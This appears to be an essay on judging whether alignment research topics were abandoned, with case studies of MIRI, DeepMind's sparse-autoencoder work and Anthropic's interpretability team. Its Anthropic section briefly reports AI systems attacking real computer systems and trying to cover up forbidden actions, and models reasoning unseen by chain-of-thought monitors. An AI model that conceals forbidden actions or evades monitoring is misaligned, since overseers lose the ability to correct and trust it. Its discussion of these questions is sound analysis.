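To try this on alignment topics, someone could start with the 2025 *Shallow review*, which released its code and about 3,300 candidate links. They could take the links for one topic, run a separate search through citations, and count the overlap. The result would cover only papers that both searches had some chance of finding, so it would exclude reports that never left a company.

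## Evidence that would show real abandonment

If a publication count still falls after corrections for late papers, new names for the topic and changed indexes, fewer people are probably working on it, but some may remain and others may intend to return. Six kinds of evidence help to show whether the topic has been abandoned, and most come from looking at people instead of papers.

### Six kinds of evidence

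The most direct evidence is a statement from the researchers that they have stopped for good. Abandonment differs from dormancy in intention, and only a statement reports what the researchers intend. But statements can go out of date. In April 2024 MIRI wrote that it was "continuing to support various technical research programs", although communication and policy were now its top priority. About two months later its Agent Foundations team left, so the statement was a poor guide to that team's future, even if it was accurate when written.

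A researcher's silence is even harder to interpret, because some people aren't free to speak. In June 2024 MIRI relayed a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox about agreements that barred people who left OpenAI from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreements existed. Anyone who broke the agreement risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's executives later said they would not enforce the agreements. Someone under such an agreement might know that the company had dropped a topic and say nothing.

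It also helps to find out where people went. If everyone who worked on a topic now works on something else, they have probably abandoned it, but a departure alone shows much less. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI, following the May resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about his employer rather than the research. By 2025 Arb Research listed him as the head of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team.

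Other people who left OpenAI also stayed in alignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists 14 names under "Old-school OpenAI" among its inactive agendas, and at least five of them reappear in the 2025 edition. Besides Leike, they include Jacob Hilton, who works on heuristic explanations, and Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote about AI agents that obey the law. These are very different problems, so staying in the field doesn't show that someone kept their topic.

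Lost funding and unfilled posts are harder to fake than statements, but funding that supports one topic can be listed under another. The 2024 review lists ARIA, a British research funder, as a supporter of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. According to a footnote, the support was indirect, because ARIA was paying for Kosoy's work on guaranteed safe AI. A search of ARIA's grants for the agenda's name could easily have missed this. Funding can also continue after published figures stop. The 2024 review reported $123,000 in publicly announced funding for the agenda, but in 2025 the compilers stopped collecting such figures for any agenda.

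A refutation or a better method gives researchers a reason not to return to a topic, if they accept it. The proofs in *Perceptrons* were correct, but several groups kept working on neural networks. Even when everyone accepts that a method has been refuted, the problem it addressed can remain open.

A lack of new students or other entrants is an early warning of abandonment, although the number of people working on the topic may fall slowly. If ten people work on a topic, a tenth of them leave each year and nobody joins, about six remain after five years. Thesis titles, fellowship projects and first-time authors make it fairly easy to check whether people are joining. A lack of entrants is misleading when it reflects a shortage of places rather than a lack of interest. For example, a fellowship whose only theory mentor is on leave will produce no new theorists that year, however many people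 apply.

Finally, a thorough search that finds no one still using or citing a topic's ideas, under any name, is strong evidence of abandonment. Continued use is only weak evidence that work on the topic continues, because ideas can outlive the work that produced them. In a comment under MIRI's (2025) fundraising appeal, an employee wrote that many of the Agent Foundations team's ideas "have become foundational to discussions of agency". That could be true even if every member of the team had changed careers. It is also a colleague's opinion, given in a discussion about why people should donate to MIRI.

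### The Graveyard

The *Shallow reviews* put agendas and organisations with no public outputs in a given year in one list, which in 2025 carried a note that they were "active otherwise". Only those that the compilers know to be inactive go in the Graveyard. According to *Methodology*, the compilers asked people from most of the agendas about missing work, had ten friends review the 2025 draft, and then asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best.

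In 2024, keeping a separate list for silent agendas stopped the compilers from declaring externalised reasoning oversight abandoned just before research on chain-of-thought monitoring grew rapidly.

An entry in the Graveyard does not always mean that a topic was abandoned, though. The 2024 entries include an institute (Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute), a team (MIRI's) and a name ("OpenAI Superalignment Team"). They also include "Krueger Lab Cambridge", but the same edition lists "Krueger Lab Mila" among the active agendas, with an estimated one to ten FTE, so David Krueger's lab had evidently moved. The 2025 Graveyard has two entries, half of Meta's research lab FAIR and the "science of evals", and the compilers qualified the second with a link marked "but see".

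Readers also correct the lists. Steve Byrnes noticed that the 2024 edition had left out his research, which the previous edition had included. He posted a link to an account of his current work, and the compilers restored the entry. The correction depended on Byrnes reading the list, so a researcher who no longer followed the forum might have stayed off it.

Lists can also contain false signs of activity. After the 2025 edition appeared, a reader from AE Studio, which does alignment research, pointed out that all three titles listed as the company's outputs were invented, apparently by a language model. The links led to real work with different titles, so the company was active. But anyone who uses a listed output as evidence that a topic is still active should open it first.

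### MIRI's Agent Foundations team

MIRI withdrew from agent foundations gradually. By its own account, it made the topic its focus in 2013. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving into communications and governance research in 2023. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. It would have been wrong to declare the topic abandoned at MIRI in 2021, when MIRI was still paying people to work on it, but anyone who waited for the team to close would have noticed the retreat more than three years late.

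Before parting with the team, MIRI's senior leaders considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group whose restricted funds MIRI would manage. An employee explained in the comments that the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was net-positive for the work to exist, and said that MIRI sponsored some other alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

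The 2024 Graveyard lists the team with a note that some of its members "continue to work on alignment elsewhere". In the 2025 edition, Arb Research names two former members, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, under agent foundations. Under natural abstractions, it lists a paper by Eisenstat and another whose first author is Scott Garrabrant, the team's best-known member.

Of the six kinds of evidence, only the leaders' statement and the end of the jobs point towards abandonment, and both concern MIRI alone. Former members kept working, some found other funding, and Dovetail was training new people. Nobody had refuted the research either, since Soares and Yudkowsky objected only that it would take too long.

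MIRI's agent foundations team ended, and so did MIRI's support for the topic. Saying that MIRI abandoned agent foundations is therefore close to the truth, although MIRI is open to new alignment projects and could return to it. The broader claim that alignment researchers abandoned the topic is false.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break a model's internal activity into pieces called features, and researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people can understand. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting when a user intends harm, and got disappointing results.

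The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using only one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

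The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". Its disappointment is more believable because it had a stake in the method, having previously released a large set of SAEs for other researchers. It also wrote that it was not committing to giving up on SAEs, and could imagine returning if it found an important and tractable direction or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. This describes dormancy, but neither condition has a date or a measure, so the team could stay away for ten years without contradicting itself.

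Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone would not have been enough to change direction, and cited other negative findings. One was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which matched several promising SAE results with simpler methods but could not rule out that SAEs help with other tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both studies, so the two results are not fully independent reasons for dropping the method.

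Many other researchers kept working on SAEs. The 2024 review estimated that 10 to 50 FTE worked on them and listed about 17 outputs. In 2025 Arb Research, which had renamed the area sparse coding, estimated 50 to 100 FTE and listed 44 outputs. The whole list grew at least as fast over the same year, so these figures are poor evidence of growth, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse.

The count of 44 outputs includes papers arguing against SAEs, such as the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so it could rise even while people are leaving the area. Other papers in the count may have been nearly finished when DeepMind made its announcement. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is better evidence that work continued. It included new SAE research from the company's fellowship programme and described SAEs as a valuable tool, which suggests that Anthropic was still bringing people into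 the area the following year.

DeepMind's team stopped prioritising SAEs but kept them in its toolkit, and it still considered it crucial to interpret the concepts inside language models. Its change of direction then went further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that over the past year the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. By December 2025, the shift away from SAEs was starting to look longer-lasting than "for the moment" had suggested, although others were still developing the method.

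### Anthropic's interpretability team

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had been a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

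Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models also do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may no longer catch enough problems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had also proven difficult, but that doesn't refute the approach. A team that puts off a long project to deal with an emergency might well come back to it.

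Here again, the company ended a priority, while interpretability itself had become more important to it. An outsider could not have seen the change from the usual signs. The team still existed, and Lindsey, one of the people Arb Research had named for sparse coding in 2025, was still on it. The shift took place "over the past year", so the announcement came well after it began. Papers from the older agenda may keep appearing for some time.

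The evidence of abandonment is much stronger for the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind than for the wider field, if the problem is how to explain everything that happens inside a neural network. Both teams have moved away from that goal within about two years. This still doesn't show that they abandoned the problem, because a team can give a problem lower priority and keep working on it.

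### A procedure

Anyone who wants to know whether researchers abandoned a topic could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the problem, the community and the period before looking at the count.
2. Correct the count for late papers and for changes in the sources or the search.
3. Search for successors under other names, and check that they address the same problem.
4. Ask the people who used to publish on the topic whether they still spend any time on it, what would bring them back, and who else is working on it.
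5. Look for contrary signs, such as a recent talk, a funded project, a new student or a job advertisement.
6. State a graded verdict for the chosen community, such as active, reduced, dormant, probably abandoned or abandoned, and set a date to check again.

It matters most that the topic and the group of researchers are chosen before anyone looks at the evidence. After reading DeepMind's announcement, someone could choose "improving SAEs" and "that team" to get a verdict close to abandonment, or "interpretability" and "the whole field" to get the opposite. Either choice is legitimate only if it is made before seeing which verdict it produces.

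The last few replies are also worth pursuing, because a few missing answers can leave a lot of doubt about whether anyone still works on the topic. Suppose 20 people used to publish on it, and the 12 who answer have all stopped for good. If each of the other eight has a 20% chance of still working on it, independently of the rest, the chance that all eight have stopped is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If each has only a 5% chance, the chance that all eight have stopped is still only about 66%.

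Question-answer counterfactual intervals, a plan for having an AI system work out its own goals, would be a good candidate for this procedure. The 2024 review listed two people, one output and an estimated one to ten full-time equivalents for it. A year later it does not appear among the theory agendas, the organisations without outputs or the inactive agendas in the Graveyard. Its absence is a reason to write to the two people, but its status should be recorded as unknown until someone does.

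The date for checking again should depend on the verdict. A dormant topic is worth checking when the condition for returning to it is met, such as when a suitable model becomes available. For a topic judged probably abandoned, waiting a year or two gives late papers time to appear.

### Combining the evidence

Odds make it easy to combine several pieces of evidence. Odds of 1 to 4 that researchers abandoned the topic equal a probability of 20%, the starting point in the earlier calculation from a single fall. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the topic was abandoned than if it wasn't. For example, if confirmed departures occur for 80% of abandoned topics and 16% of others, they multiply the odds by 5.

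| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds of abandonment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The count fell | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The researchers confirm that they left | 5 | 15 to 4 | 79% |
| A search finds no successor | 4 | 60 to 4 | 94% |

None of the three pieces of evidence would be enough alone. If the probability of abandonment starts at 20%, the departures alone would raise it to 56%, and the failed search for a successor alone would raise it to 50%. If researchers abandon only one topic in 20, a starting probability of 5%, all three together give odds of 60 to 19, or 76%.

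The 94% is probably too high even if every multiplier is right, because simple multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose a company closes a team. Its members leave, so they write fewer papers, and nobody is left to continue the work under a new name. One decision has produced all three signs. To avoid counting it three times, each multiplier has to take the earlier evidence as given:

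Final odds = starting odds × P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | A, E₁) / P(E₂ | not A, E₁) × …

Here A means that researchers abandoned the topic, and E₁, E₂ and so on are the pieces of evidence.

Suppose the departures come first and keep their multiplier of 5. Once everyone has left, the count will probably fall whether they gave up the problem or only paused, so the multiplier for the fall might be 1.2 instead of 3. The failure to find a successor is also less surprising, so its multiplier might be 1.5 instead of 4. The odds are then 1/4 × 5 × 1.2 × 1.5, or 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69%. These multipliers are also invented, but the drop from 94% to 69% shows how much assuming independence can matter.

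Signs that work continues lower the odds of abandonment in the same way. If a new paper is five times as likely to appear when work continues as when it has stopped, it lowers the odds from 60:4 to 12:4, which is a 75% probability of abandonment. The reduction is modest because its authors might have finished the research before leaving. But if a researcher in the chosen community is still working on the problem, that rules out abandonment, whatever the odds were before.

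### Does this make abandonment impossible to prove?

A critic could point out that none of the three cases counts as a field abandoning a topic, and suspect that no case ever would, because someone might always be working on the problem in private. If that possibility is enough to rule out abandonment, the word "abandoned" is useless.

To show that a topic was abandoned, the evidence only has to make it probable that a named community stopped working on it. Certainty would require interviewing everyone in the world who might be thinking about, say, agent foundations, which nobody can do. But someone could ask all eight members of a research group, or check whether one organisation still pays anybody to work on the topic. MIRI's decision comes close to showing abandonment within one organisation. For the whole field, "probably abandoned" may be the most anyone can say, and that is often enough.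 A funder deciding whether to revive a topic would make much the same choice whether nobody worked on it or one person did so at weekends.

The standard is better at preventing false reports of abandonment than at detecting real abandonment. If a topic's last researcher left quietly, never explained the decision and doesn't answer letters, the topic may remain "unknown" for years. Lowering the standard would catch more of these cases, but it would also label topics abandoned while people are still working on them.

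### Are statements too cheap to count?

The opposite objection is that researchers rarely admit to giving up on a topic. They may call it "paused" because that sounds better, or because they might want a grant for it later. If so, a standard that depends on stated intentions can miss topics that researchers have in fact abandoned.

A researcher's admission of having given up a topic is much stronger evidence than a claim to have only paused. Suppose 40% of researchers who have given up a topic say so, while the rest say they have paused, and 2% of those who have only paused say they have given up. An admission is then 20 times as likely from someone who has given up as from someone who has paused, so it raises the probability of abandonment from 50% to 95%. A claim to have paused lowers it only from 50% to 38%, because most researchers who have given up also say they have paused.

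Researchers' actions can show how credible they are when they deny abandoning a topic. Keeping a student on the topic, turning down a better-paid job for it or setting aside a day a week for it requires some sacrifice. If a researcher who claims to have paused does none of these things, and doesn't return when the stated reason for pausing has gone, the claim deserves little weight. An admission of abandonment can also be insincere, for instance when a company misleads competitors by saying it has dropped a topic, but that is probably much rarer.

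In its 2025 statement about SAEs, the DeepMind team gave conditions for returning to the work, so the useful test is whether anyone has since met them. If other researchers solve the main problems with SAEs and the team still does nothing to develop them, it will be reasonable to conclude that the team has abandoned that work.
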